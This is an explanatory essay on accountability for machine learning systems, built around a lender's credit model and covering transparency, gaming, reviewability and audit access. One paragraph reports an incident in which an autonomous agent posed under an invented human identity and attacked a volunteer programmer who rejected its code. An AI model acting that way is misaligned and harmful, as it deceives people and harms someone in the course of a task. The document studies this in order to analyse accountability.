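# Accountable machine learning: how transparency, explainability, robustness, fairness and bias fit together

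## What it means to hold someone to account for a machine learning system

The people and organisations that build or use a machine learning system are accountable for it when they must explain and justify it to someone who can question the explanation and impose consequences. Banks use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, parole boards to estimate who will reoffend, hospitals to look for tumours in scans, and tax offices to choose whom to inspect. The people affected usually cannot see how the system produced its result, and sometimes the organisation that runs it cannot tell them. Many authors argue that accountability in these settings requires transparency, explainability, robustness, fairness and the detection of bias. They disagree about how much transparency is needed. Some want the data, model and decision process open to everyone, while others want to give each questioner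 only the access they need.

### A lender and its model

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, meaning fail to repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether each one repaid. These records are the training data, and each characteristic used to make the prediction, such as income, is a feature. A computer adjusts a rule linking the features to the outcome, step by step, until the rule makes few errors on the past cases. The finished rule is the model. It uses a new applicant's features to produce a score, in this case an estimated probability of default between 0 and 1. The lender picks a threshold, say 0.20, and refuses everyone who scores above it.

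Developers normally keep some of the records, often a fifth, out of the training and test the model on those, because a model can fit old cases so closely that it fails on new ones. Prediction is also difficult because, as Paul de Laat (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, a history of credit card use is only an indicator of whether someone will repay a different debt later. The prediction can therefore be wrong even when every fact in the applicant's file is correct. By contrast, a restaurant ranking adds up reviews of the food, which is what the ranking is about.

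Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted. At a threshold of 0.20, the model flags 60 borrowers who defaulted and 100 who repaid. The 100 who repaid are false positives, and the 40 defaulters the model missed are false negatives. The model is right in 860 of the 1,000 cases, fewer than the 900 that a policy of lending to everybody would have got right. A higher threshold would reduce the false positives but miss more defaulters. The data cannot determine how many more false negatives to accept for fewer false positives, so somebody at the lender has to choose. Once the model is in use, the lender also can't count the false positives, because it never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid.

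### Actor, forum and consequences

The word "accountability" has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Writers on algorithms most often start from a definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, devised for the institutions of the European Union. Under the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), one party, the actor, owes another, the forum, an explanation and a defence of what it has done. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. Bovens kept the definition narrow because the word had become a general term of praise for good government in political speech, and he wanted a test of whether a given official or agency was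 accountable at all.

Account-giving in this sense usually has three stages: informing, debating and judging. Publishing information completes only part of the first. If the lender put its list of features, a summary of its training data and its error rates on its website, nobody in particular would have the job of reading them. A refused applicant who read them and objected to one of the features might get no reply, because the lender has promised none. A journalist might show that half the records date from before a recession, and the lender could go on using the model unchanged. Publishing more documents would not help, because there would still be no reader with a mandate, no duty on the lender to respond, and no consequences for a poor response. For this reason, Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite that is "not enough" to constitute accountability.

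Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some would count reporting, justifying and debating as sufficient. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information, though he adds that the forum need not use the sanction. The forum also need not have the power to impose sanctions itself. For example, an ombudsman can often only make recommendations, and parliament or the press supplies the pressure. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanction, because understanding a powerful system does nothing to offset the power of whoever runs it.

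Kun also observes that discussions of AI tend to skip the debating stage. He compared his own model with a seven-stage scheme for audits, in which someone examines a system against stated criteria and reports the result. The scheme was based on interviews with experts and a review of 435 auditing tools. It covers gathering information, analysing performance and publishing findings, but does not explicitly include a debate in which the organisation answers and the forum questions it further. In the lender's case, a regulator would use that debate to ask why the threshold is 0.20 and not 0.30.

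Judgement also requires standards, which Bovens's short definition leaves implicit. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, makes them one of five required elements, along with actor, forum, process and implications. The lender can more easily dismiss a newspaper's verdict as opinion than a court's, because a court applies statutes and precedents while a newspaper judges by what its readers will find outrageous.

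Johnson (2022) raises a sharper objection in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*. She reads Bovens's account as assuming that actor and forum both believe the actor owes an explanation. She imagines a citizens' group asking a company what chemicals its factory is releasing into the local water, and the company declining because no law obliges it to answer. It seems wrong to her to conclude simply that the company is not accountable. New practices of accountability start with such demands, and she thinks accountability for algorithms is still at that early stage. A consumer group that writes to the lender is in much the same position. It cannot compel an answer, but it can generate bad publicity, which Bovens counts as a consequence.

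### Who answers to whom

In the lender example, the actor is the lender. It is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, whether or not it built the model. The account is about the model. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* quotes a definition by Maranka Wieringa in which the algorithmic system is likewise the "topic" of the explanation. If a software company supplied the model, that company may be a second actor, answerable for how it built and tested the product.

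Bovens sorts accountability by forum into political, legal, administrative, professional and social kinds, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies the scheme to automated decisions. For a private lender, the forums that matter most are courts, the financial regulator, auditors, consumer groups and the refused applicant. The applicant wants to know why she was refused and whether she can do anything about it. The regulator wants to know whether refusals or errors fall more heavily on one group than another, which no single applicant's file can show. A court wants to know whether the lender obeyed the law. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes: one actor answers to many forums, each with its own criteria. Forums can also work in sequence. Cobbe, Lee and Singh mention the Apple Card, a credit card. Customers complained that its algorithm gave men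 higher limits than women, and regulators, who had the authority to demand an answer, then investigated.

### Barriers to accountability

A forum can have every formal power and still find no one who will answer. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers had created. Her concern drew on cases such as the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine whose use led to deaths and injuries at six sites. The US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to *Therac-25*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas. Nissenbaum returned to the barriers with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which argues that machine learning has made all four worse.

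Helen Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability the problem of "many hands". A data broker may have sold a lender some of its records, a software firm supplied the model, an in-house team adjusted it, and a credit committee set the threshold. If the model then rejects reliable applicants from one district, the fault could lie with any of them or with the combination. Cooper and colleagues point out that bias can enter with the choice of dataset and grow while developers select among models, and that ready-made components bring in contributors who have never heard of the lender. They consider tracing the fault difficult but technically tractable. Bovens, who studied the same problem in government departments, suggests holding the organisation to account as a body and leaving it to work out internally who did what. This suits the refused applicant well, but it helps less when the lender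 says the defect is in a product it bought and isn't allowed to inspect.

Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as an unavoidable part of software and nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model makes errors even when it works as its developers intended. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy, whose makers can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected errors. The lender could say the same about its 100 false positives. But what counts as unavoidable changes as better testing tools become available, and failing to use them starts to look like negligence.

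Another excuse is to blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. "The system declined your application" is true but leaves out the committee that chose 0.20. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company can switch between this excuse and the previous one. When challenged over a single refusal, it can say that the model is performing within its stated error rate, and if the forum rejects that, it can call the refusal a bug.

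Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software firms assert strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for harm in the licence. A vendor can thus cite trade secrets to refuse an independent audit and its terms of service to reject an injured customer's claim. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for some harms, which would require the party best placed to prevent them to pay compensation without proof of fault. They distinguish this from accountability, because compensating victims doesn't require answering to them. A lender under strict liability might settle every claim without ever explaining why it refused someone a loan.

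De Laat added opacity to these four. Banks and insurers keep their models secret as intellectual property, and he found it more surprising that tax authorities and police forces do the same. Outsiders can probe a secret system by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs, but this is laborious and yields limited information. He argues that discussion of algorithmic decisions can hardly begin while the systems remain opaque, though he would reserve full disclosure for oversight bodies. Cobbe and colleagues list several sources of opacity besides secrecy, including the mismatch between a model's mathematics and human reasoning. Opacity can also be "unwitting", when staff don't think to record what they did. If nobody at the lender wrote down why the threshold is 0.20, for example, ordering the lender to disclose its records won't reveal the reason.

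All of these accounts assume that somebody could answer if the obstacles were gone. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) dispute this for some systems in *No One to Blame*. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with professionals, they derived 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability is unachievable unless the arrangement itself changes. They found 17 of the 20 in OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the incident they examined, an agent using an invented human identity had attacked a volunteer programmer who rejected its code, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. The list is a tool for diagnosis, and they applied it to only one case, using three public documents. In lending, by contrast, the lender has a name, an address, a licence and assets, so a forum has somebody to summon, and the barriers to accountability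 seem removable.

### The five components

Transparency is access to information about a system, including its data, its model, its use and the organisation around it. Explainability is the ability to give a person correct, understandable reasons for a system's output. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing as specified when inputs, populations or conditions change, as when a recession alters which borrowers default. Bias is a systematic error or difference in data or outputs, which an analyst can measure before anyone judges it. Fairness is the standard people use to judge whether differences in treatment or outcome are acceptable.

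No single text establishes these five as the standard list. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022) comes close, discussing transparency, fairness, bias and robustness in connection with accountability to an external forum. Official frameworks, which *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) compares, also include privacy, safety and security. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) notes that designers and developers sometimes use "transparency" and "explainability" as synonyms. The two need separate names because the lender could give an applicant every number in its model and still leave her with no idea why it refused her. It could also tell her accurately that her recent missed payments were decisive without revealing anything about the records behind the model.

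## Why full transparency is not the standard

A lender that answers to a regulator, a court, the press and its applicants could try to satisfy them all by publishing everything. De Laat starts from this position, which he calls total transparency. An organisation would open every phase of its work to the public, from collecting the data to building the model and using it for decisions. The lender would release its records of past borrowers, the model, the training procedure, and a justification of how much of each decision it leaves to the computer. De Laat wants every phase open because faults carry over from one to the next. If the records contain more errors about one group of borrowers than another, the model will reproduce the flaw, and somebody who sees only the model may not find its source.

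He argues for this default on the grounds that whoever calls the lender to account needs material to inspect, and full publication always provides it. He then considers four objections. Publication could expose private data, let people game the system or stigmatise a group, and weaken companies' competitive edge. It might also achieve little, because many machine-learned models are so hard to read. He concludes that only oversight bodies should have full access, while each person affected gets an explanation of the decision about them. To reach that conclusion, he also has to assume that an oversight body can hold the information without causing the same harms and will question the lender on everyone else's behalf.

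De Laat finds that total transparency works for the hotel and restaurant rankings on sites such as TripAdvisor. The objections to it are all weaker there than they are for a lender. Customers write the reviews for publication, so nobody loses privacy. A hotelier who learns that cleanliness counts has a reason to keep the rooms clean. Openness helps the site compete, because visitors have little reason to trust a secret ranking. The formula is a weighted sum of ratings, which anyone can follow. Some hoteliers buy fake reviews, but the site has to police those whether or not it publishes the formula.

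### Privacy

The lender's training data describe the finances of past borrowers. De Laat expects that if anyone could obtain these data to check the model, copies would leak and be used for other purposes, as already happens through data brokers. Deleting the names would not fully solve this. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that a postcode, sex and month of birth can together be enough to identify a person, and that the law sometimes forbids releasing financial or medical data at all. De Laat would instead let oversight bodies demand whole databases and let each borrower inspect her own entries.

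This is a good reason to withhold the records, but not to withhold much else. The lender could publish its list of features, its threshold and its error rates without disclosing anyone's records.

### Gaming and stigma

If a lender publishes its model, applicants can change the behavior it measures. De Laat's examples include borrowers who get rid of their credit cards because the lender counts card use against them, and tax evaders who stop making the large charitable donations that attract inspectors. The model then becomes less accurate because its features predict less well.

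Moritz Hardt and his co-authors asked in *Strategic Classification* (2015) whether a public rule could do about as well as a secret one. They modeled the problem as a game in which a lender publishes a rule and each applicant then alters her features if approval is worth the effort or expense. A lender that foresees these changes can allow for them. Suppose everyone with a true credit score of 600 or more will repay, and applicants can add up to 20 points through tricks, such as opening and closing accounts, that don't affect their ability to repay. If the lender announces a pass mark of 600, applicants with true scores as low as 580 can reach it, so the lender announces 620 instead. Applicants between 600 and 620 can then raise their scores enough to pass, and those below 600 can't. The lender sorts everybody correctly, but some good borrowers have to do pointless work.

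Now suppose the lender keeps the 620 cutoff secret and applicants believe it is 610. Those with 600 raise their scores only to 610, and those with 615 do nothing because they think they are safe. The lender refuses them all, although all would have repaid. A 10-point error in the applicants' guess denies a loan to everyone in a 20-point band. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analysed this mechanism in general and called the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity.

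Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, by simulating applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few results to learn from, and still by about 4 points when they had 4,096 each. When applicants had little information, the lender wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under an open rule. In one simulated case, a woman whose friends had nearly all failed to get loans changed her application because of what she saw, and the lender refused her when it would have accepted her true details. Secrecy therefore did most harm to people with few useful connections. However, the applicants were simulated, and the lender used a rule designed for people who know it. A lender that could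 predict applicants' wrong guesses would do better, and the researchers also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a lender that can change its rule after every applicant. Applicants don't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the old ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the lender's errors by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of profiles that applicants can disguise as a single profile. Both results assume that a perfect rule exists and that the lender learns without randomising, so they show that secrecy can backfire badly but not how often it does. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*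 (2023) suggests that hiding information helps against an opponent who wants the lender to fail, but backfires with applicants because they only want approval and the lender can predict their behaviour better when they know the rule.

Publishing how a model makes decisions can also make it less accurate, because people can game it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) recruited 1,557 people in Kenya for a trial modelled on digital credit, in which lenders score customers by how they use their phones. An app recorded each person's phone use and offered, for example, up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to anyone it classified as a high earner. When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average. It fell by about 8 per cent for models that took account of how hard each behaviour is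 to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier to manipulate than calls.

These findings are compatible with the results on secrecy. The comparison group in the Kenyan study knew less about the rule, whereas Ghalme and colleagues' applicants had been studying it and had got it partly wrong. A new lender might benefit from secrecy until its customers start sharing information about its decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to try to reconstruct the secret score of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring system.

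How much gaming matters also depends on the feature. Kroll and colleagues expect people to game features that are easy to change and only loosely connected to what the model predicts. Annual income is hard to change, so a lender risks little by disclosing that it counts. Other features are easy to change, but the lender benefits when applicants change them. An applicant who pays off her debts because the lender counts them becomes a safer borrower. That leaves features such as the number of credit cards, which an applicant can change without changing the risk. The lender could give these less weight instead of hiding them. A tax authority has a better case for secrecy, since an evader who knows the warning signs can remove them and go on evading. But if the authority also audits some returns at random, even an evader who knows every sign can't be sure of escaping.

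In 2017 de Laat thought that models that withstand manipulation were mainly a prospect for the future, and he would have kept the indicators from the public in the meantime. The Kenyan results suggest that such models already remove much of the disadvantage of openness, at least for simple rules. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a revision of their study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) maintain that their rules stay stable even when fully public.

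De Laat takes the worry about stigma from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. If a model treats belonging to an ethnic group as a warning sign, publishing that fact may deepen the group's sense of discrimination and suggest to everyone else that something is wrong with its members. A lender whose model used nationality would face this problem. But refusing applicants on that basis harms them whether or not anyone publishes the reason, and secrecy deprives them of the evidence they need to object. De Laat also mentions removing such features or correcting for their effects, with some loss of accuracy. Unlike secrecy, these options change how the lender treats people.

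### Trade secrets

Full transparency would require a lender to show its rivals a model it had spent years developing. De Laat replies that companies built on open-source software survive by being better and faster than their competitors, but he concedes that few firms accept this argument and that only a long political fight would change their minds. As a compromise, he proposes that boards bound to secrecy inspect the models. This seems about right for a private lender, because the harm comes from competitors reading the formula, and the boards don't compete with the lender.

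The case for commercial secrecy is weaker when a public body uses the model, because a tax office has no market share to protect, although its supplier might. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on how governments buy AI, cites a study of 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it covers only records an agency controls and exempts trade secrets. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, requesters could not use the Act to obtain the records of the private contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle.

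The essay proposes that agencies favour bidders who commit to openness, or make data-sharing a condition of the contract. This seems a strong reply to the trade-secret objection in the public sector, since an agency that cannot disclose its model has often agreed to terms that prevent it. The change would take time to work, because existing contracts would still bind agencies.

### Opacity

A lender could publish every detail of its model and still have a model that nobody understands. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, distinguish opacity caused by secrecy, by readers' lack of technical knowledge, and by the complexity of the system itself. Publishing a model removes only the secrecy. An applicant who is refused a loan could ask a statistician for help, but if the model is complex enough, the statistician won't understand it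 either.

De Laat explains how models became so hard to interpret. A single decision tree sorts applicants through a series of questions, such as whether they earn more than a given amount and whether they have missed a payment. Anyone can trace an applicant's path through it. Developers found that combining many trees made predictions more accurate. In boosting, they typically train 25 to 50 trees in succession, each time giving extra weight to the cases the previous tree got wrong, and add up the results. In bagging, they train several hundred trees on random samples of the data and take a majority vote. If 180 of 300 trees vote to refuse an applicant, each by a different path, no single path explains the refusal. A neural network is even harder to interpret, because its developers can print every number in it and still not learn how much each feature contributed to the result.

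De Laat answers that developers can choose models that people can read, or use methods that recover the reasons for a decision afterwards, and he would accept some loss of accuracy for this. The objection does not apply when the lender uses a readable model, and it is weaker against other models than it first appears. A regulator can run an unreadable model on thousands of past cases and count the errors in each group without understanding how the model reached any of its decisions. De Laat considers this technical check important but not enough for full accountability. It offers almost nothing to the refused applicant, who wants reasons.

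### Code, rules and cases

Kroll and colleagues question the more basic assumption that anyone who has a system's source code knows its rule. In machine learning, the code contains the procedure for learning a rule from data, so the rule depends on the data too. Two lenders could use identical code to train models on different sets of borrowers, then refuse different people. Someone who read the code would learn very little about either lender's decisions.

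Even if the lender also released the trained model, the refused applicant wouldn't know whether the lender had used it in her case. An employee might have overridden it, or the lender might have run an older version. Kroll and colleagues point out that the system's logs don't settle this, because an outsider without the code, the inputs and the full operating environment cannot tell whether the logs are accurate. Publishing a program also doesn't show that its random choices were used fairly. The United States awards some visas by lottery, and an official with a published, perfectly fair lottery program could run it repeatedly until a friend won, and the winning run would look like any other. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so a disclosed version is out of date before anyone has read it.

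For these reasons, Kroll and colleagues want designers to build in evidence that a system applied the same rule to everyone, a property they call procedural regularity. The cryptographic methods they propose can provide this evidence while keeping the rule secret. They compare this with courts, which routinely decide cases without seeing sealed juvenile records or illegally obtained evidence. The comparison is limited because a judge who never sees a sealed record still knows the law she is applying, whereas here the rule may be secret. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, applying a rule consistently doesn't make it a good one. The lender could prove that it held every applicant to a threshold of 0.20 and still have no defensible reason for choosing that threshold.

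### Transparency as an ideal

*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticises the ideal of transparency more generally. Supporters of the ideal tend to assume that people who can observe a system will learn how it works and can then govern it. Ananny and Crawford describe ten limitations of the ideal, several of which would remain even if the lender honestly published everything.

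Exposure has no effect on organisations that can safely ignore it. Data brokers, for example, have so far withstood years of calls for openness. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on information, and they may lack the time or skill to do so. Complete access may not be enough even for experts. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had full access to the system but could not say precisely where the fault lay.

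Too much information can also hide what matters. Ananny and Crawford borrow a distinction from the communication scholar Cynthia Stohl and her colleagues between inadvertent opacity, where important facts get lost in a mass of disclosed material, and strategic opacity, where an organisation creates the mass on purpose. Their example is an organisation that answers a request for records by printing them all on hundreds of reams of paper. If the regulator asked our lender about its threshold, the lender could send every version of the model it had ever run, several years of logs, and somewhere among them the committee minutes that explain the 0.20. It would have complied in full, but the regulator would have been better off with the minutes alone. The amount disclosed is therefore a poor measure of how much a forum can find out, although the distinction doesn't show how common strategic opacity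 is.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system as well as inside it, at the people, institutions and practices around the code. At the lender, this would mean studying the credit committee, the staff who can override a score and the people who handle complaints. They offer more questions than disclosure rules, so a legislator would find their proposal hard to apply directly. It would require the lender to reveal more about itself, not less, because most of what they want examined lies outside the model. Hayes and colleagues also hold that complete transparency of an algorithm is not always necessary or sufficient, and that accountability requires information about the algorithm's surroundings as well. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, add that there can be no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience.

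### Trusting the overseers

De Laat's oversight bodies would provide such an audience, but the public would have to trust them. He accepts that accountability would then take place "behind closed doors". The Knight Institute essay objects that this leaves out the purpose of freedom of information law, which is to let citizens take part in government and not only to have experts supervise it. People in a neighbourhood where the police use a predictive system may want to argue about whether the police should have it at all, which a confidential finding that it works as specified wouldn't settle.

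The essay similarly complains that Kroll and colleagues' methods could reassure people that an organisation had followed its rules while leaving developers free to decide those rules. This is partly unfair, because Kroll and colleagues also describe checks that members of the public could carry out without relying on the organisation. But those checks can only confirm properties that somebody has already specified, and citizens may disagree with the specification.

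Opening records to everyone doesn't guarantee public participation either. According to the same essay, businesses now make the overwhelming majority of requests under the Freedom of Information Act, often to gather commercial intelligence. The more serious weakness in de Laat's proposal is that there may be no institution with the mandate, staff and time to inspect the lender. In that case, letting only overseers see the model amounts to keeping it secret.

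The objections to full transparency therefore support graded disclosure, in which different people get different access. Only inspectors should see borrowers' records, though each borrower has a right to see her own. The lender should show inspectors the whole model, and it has good grounds to withhold from the public only the parts that rivals could copy or applicants could easily exploit. A public body has even fewer grounds for withholding parts of its model. None of the objections justifies hiding that the lender uses a model, what the model is for, who supplied it, how often it is wrong or why the threshold is 0.20. The public needs at least that much to judge whether the overseer is doing its job. De Laat himself regards the restrictions as provisional, and would open models to everyone once developers routinely build ones that resist manipulation and that people can understand.

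## What makes transparency sufficient

Under graded disclosure, somebody has to work out how much access each person should get, which depends on what the organisation discloses, to whom, and for which judgement. A disclosure is sufficient when the forum receiving it can use it to tell whether the organisation has met the relevant standard. If the lender's file would look the same whether or not the lender had broken a rule, it is insufficient for judging compliance with that rule, however long it is.

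In the lender's test on past borrowers, the model wrongly flagged 100 of the 900 who repaid, or about 11 per cent. Suppose the lender publishes that rate, and a regulator wants to know whether the errors fall more heavily on immigrants. Of the 900, 600 were born in the country and 300 abroad. If 67 of the errors fell on people born in the country and 33 on those born abroad, the error rate would be about 11 per cent for each group. If the split were 40 and 60, the rates would be about 7 per cent and 20 per cent. The published rate is the same in both cases, so the regulator needs the error rate for each group. The comparison doesn't require borrowers' names, though an auditor who doubted the counts might need individual records to check them.

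### Four tests and five forums

Cobbe and colleagues set four tests for the information an organisation provides. It should be relevant to the accountability relationship, which depends on who owes the account, to whom and in what form. It should be accurate, which for them includes being complete and representative. It should be proportionate, with as much detail as the forum is likely to need. The people who receive it should be able to understand it.

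Information can pass most of these tests and still mislead. Suppose the lender answers a complaint about its refusals with 50 case files, all genuine, relevant and easy to read, but picks the 50 that its staff handled best. The files are not representative, so the regulator learns little about the other refusals. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that incomplete records can lead people to misidentify the source of a problem. If the lender logs only what its model does, a cluster of bad refusals at one branch will look like a fault in the model, even if staff there have been mistyping applicants' incomes.

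Because completeness favors more disclosure and proportionality favors less, the tests don't settle how much to disclose until somebody specifies the question. The table below specifies it for the lender, assuming that the lender bought its model from a software vendor. The vendor owes the lender an account of the product, so the lender is a forum as well as an actor.

| Forum | What it has to judge | What it needs | What it can usually do without |
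|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Whether the decision about her was right, and whether she can contest or change it | The data the lender used about her, the main reasons, what would have changed the result, and how to appeal | The code and other borrowers' records |
| Lender, as deployer | Whether the model suits its applicants, and how staff should use the scores | The intended use, the population in the training data, error rates by group, and known weaknesses | The vendor's training code |
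| Auditor | Whether the system meets stated criteria | Access to the model, test data, records of how people built and used it, and staff to question | Borrowers' names, for most tests |
| Court | Whether the lender obeyed the law in the case before it | The inputs, model version and human actions behind the decision, with evidence that the records are genuine | Material with no bearing on the dispute |
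| Public | Whether lenders should use such models, and whether anyone competent is checking this one | The purpose, supplier, error rates, reason for the threshold, and what the auditor saw and found | Individual records and the exact formula |

The applicant's list is short partly because she should not have to audit the lender. Cobbe and colleagues see no clear reason why ordinary people should have to assess the models that organisations use on them, especially when those people have little choice but to accept the results. Someone else has to look for patterns across applicants, and the public has to know whether anyone has done so.

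### Keeping records for a later review

An organisation can only disclose what it has recorded. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to design the whole decision process so that someone can examine it afterwards, a property they call reviewability. They took the idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public officials. A court reviewing such a decision generally asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was the best decision. The official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. The official may take advice but may not delegate the whole decision, and has no general duty to give reasons.

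Under this approach, a judge can examine much of an automated decision without knowing how the model works. She can check which features the developers selected, where the training data came from, what the lender entered about this applicant and what its loan officer did with the score. If the officer approved every recommendation within two seconds, the judge has grounds to ask whether he made a decision at all. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same method of review to private companies, but use whatever standards bind the company rather than the legal standards for public bodies.

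The framework divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For commissioning, the lender would record why it wanted a model and keep its assessment of the likely effects and its contract with the vendor. For model building, it would record where the data came from, how developers filled in missing incomes, and which alternatives they tried and discarded. For each decision, it would log the inputs, the score, the model version and what the staff did. For investigation, it would record later audits and disclosures, including what it released, to whom and on what legal basis.

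Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what staff actually do, because daily practice often departs from the manual. They also want contracts that let customers audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information. In an Australian case they cite, an applicant could not get information on how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it.

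Detailed records also create risks. A complete history of the lender's decisions would reveal a lot about its customers, and police forces or people running surveillance programmes might want it. Keeping everything would also be expensive and make the useful parts hard to find. So the lender has to predict, before any dispute, which forums will ask which questions. If it discloses too little, it can release more later, but if it didn't log which version of the model it used in March, it may never be able to find out. Cobbe and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it, so they don't show how often organisations would predict correctly. They also accept that even good records reveal little about business models or the power that automation gives an organisation.

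### Answering to the public or to auditors

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) distinguishes direct from indirect public accountability. In the direct form, a public body discloses information to citizens, who judge it themselves. In the indirect form, it discloses information to auditors, who examine it on the citizens' behalf. The auditors must have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and somebody, such as a court, must be able to impose sanctions. The auditors must also be accountable to the public.

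Loi and Spielkamp take the financial audit as their model. The law requires a company to have its accounts audited and to make the results available to shareholders, tax authorities or an oversight institution. Other institutions supervise the auditors. Loi and Spielkamp concede that these systems often fail, "sometimes spectacularly".

Truthful answers are not always satisfactory. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public employee who uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers have trained her badly, given her little time and encouraged her to use the software for every post. When asked for her reasons, she honestly says that the software seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. She doesn't know that it is unsuited to this post. An auditor who can question only her will get a sincere account that explains very little. The auditor also needs to question the managers who set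 her deadlines and the company that built the software.

Whether indirect accountability is enough depends on why people want transparency. Loi and Spielkamp discuss four reasons. Publicity may deter misconduct, but perhaps only in the few cases that interest the media. Disclosure may improve a system by exposing it to expert criticism, but a small, selected group of experts can often provide that. It may help people decide whether to use a system, but people dealing with a government office often have no alternative. These three reasons depend on the effects of disclosure, so an audit with the same effects would do as well.

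The fourth reason is that citizens of a democracy are entitled to hold their government to account, whether or not this improves its decisions. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a software company whose chief executive has sounder principles than the government and builds them into the government's software. People are better off, but they live under a benevolent technocracy instead of governing themselves. Loi and Spielkamp think an audit can satisfy this reason too if elected legislators create the auditors' powers, because citizens then exercise control through their representatives. This is persuasive when the auditor checks whether an agency has followed the legislature's rules, but less so when the dispute is over whether the agency should use a system at all, as in the Knight Institute essay.

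A private lender could also hire an auditor voluntarily. Loi and Spielkamp think this produces accountability only if the lender's reputation depends on the quality of its controls, because consumers then punish bad practice by going elsewhere. The arrangement fails if a lender can gain the same reputation by hiring an undemanding auditor. They compared their account with 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector and found little awareness that direct and indirect accountability depend on different rights. Many guidelines recommended testing and documentation, which are good management but don't create accountability unless somebody outside the organisation has a right to ask about the results.

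### What different kinds of access can establish

Auditors who have the right to ask questions also need the kind of access that lets them find the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds: black-box access, which only lets auditors submit inputs and observe outputs; white-box access to the model's internal workings; and "outside-the-box" access to information about the model's development and deployment. They argue that rigorous audits need all three.

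An auditor can learn a good deal about the lender from outputs alone. She could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's district. If the score changes, the district affects it, either directly or through something the system looks up from it. Showing that a fault is absent is harder. If she tries 3,000 applications drawn at random and finds no serious error, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such applications would produce one, because if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But this applies only to applications like those in her sample, so she would still know little about an unusual combination of features she never tried, or about next year's applicants if they are different.

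White-box access lets an auditor search for such combinations deliberately. In a neural network, she can calculate how much a small change in each input would move the output, and use this to adjust the inputs towards a failure. She can also examine the model's internal calculations, or train a copy further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary tests missed. Casper and colleagues point out that searches using this information generally find failures more efficiently than searches using outputs alone.

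The advantage is much smaller for a simple credit model. Suppose the lender's model multiplies each of ten features by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability by a standard formula. It contains only 11 unknown numbers, and an auditor who sees exact scores can calculate them all from 11 suitably chosen applications. Black-box access therefore reveals almost everything about this model and does little to protect it as a trade secret. If the system returned only "approve" or "refuse", the auditor would need to submit many more applications.

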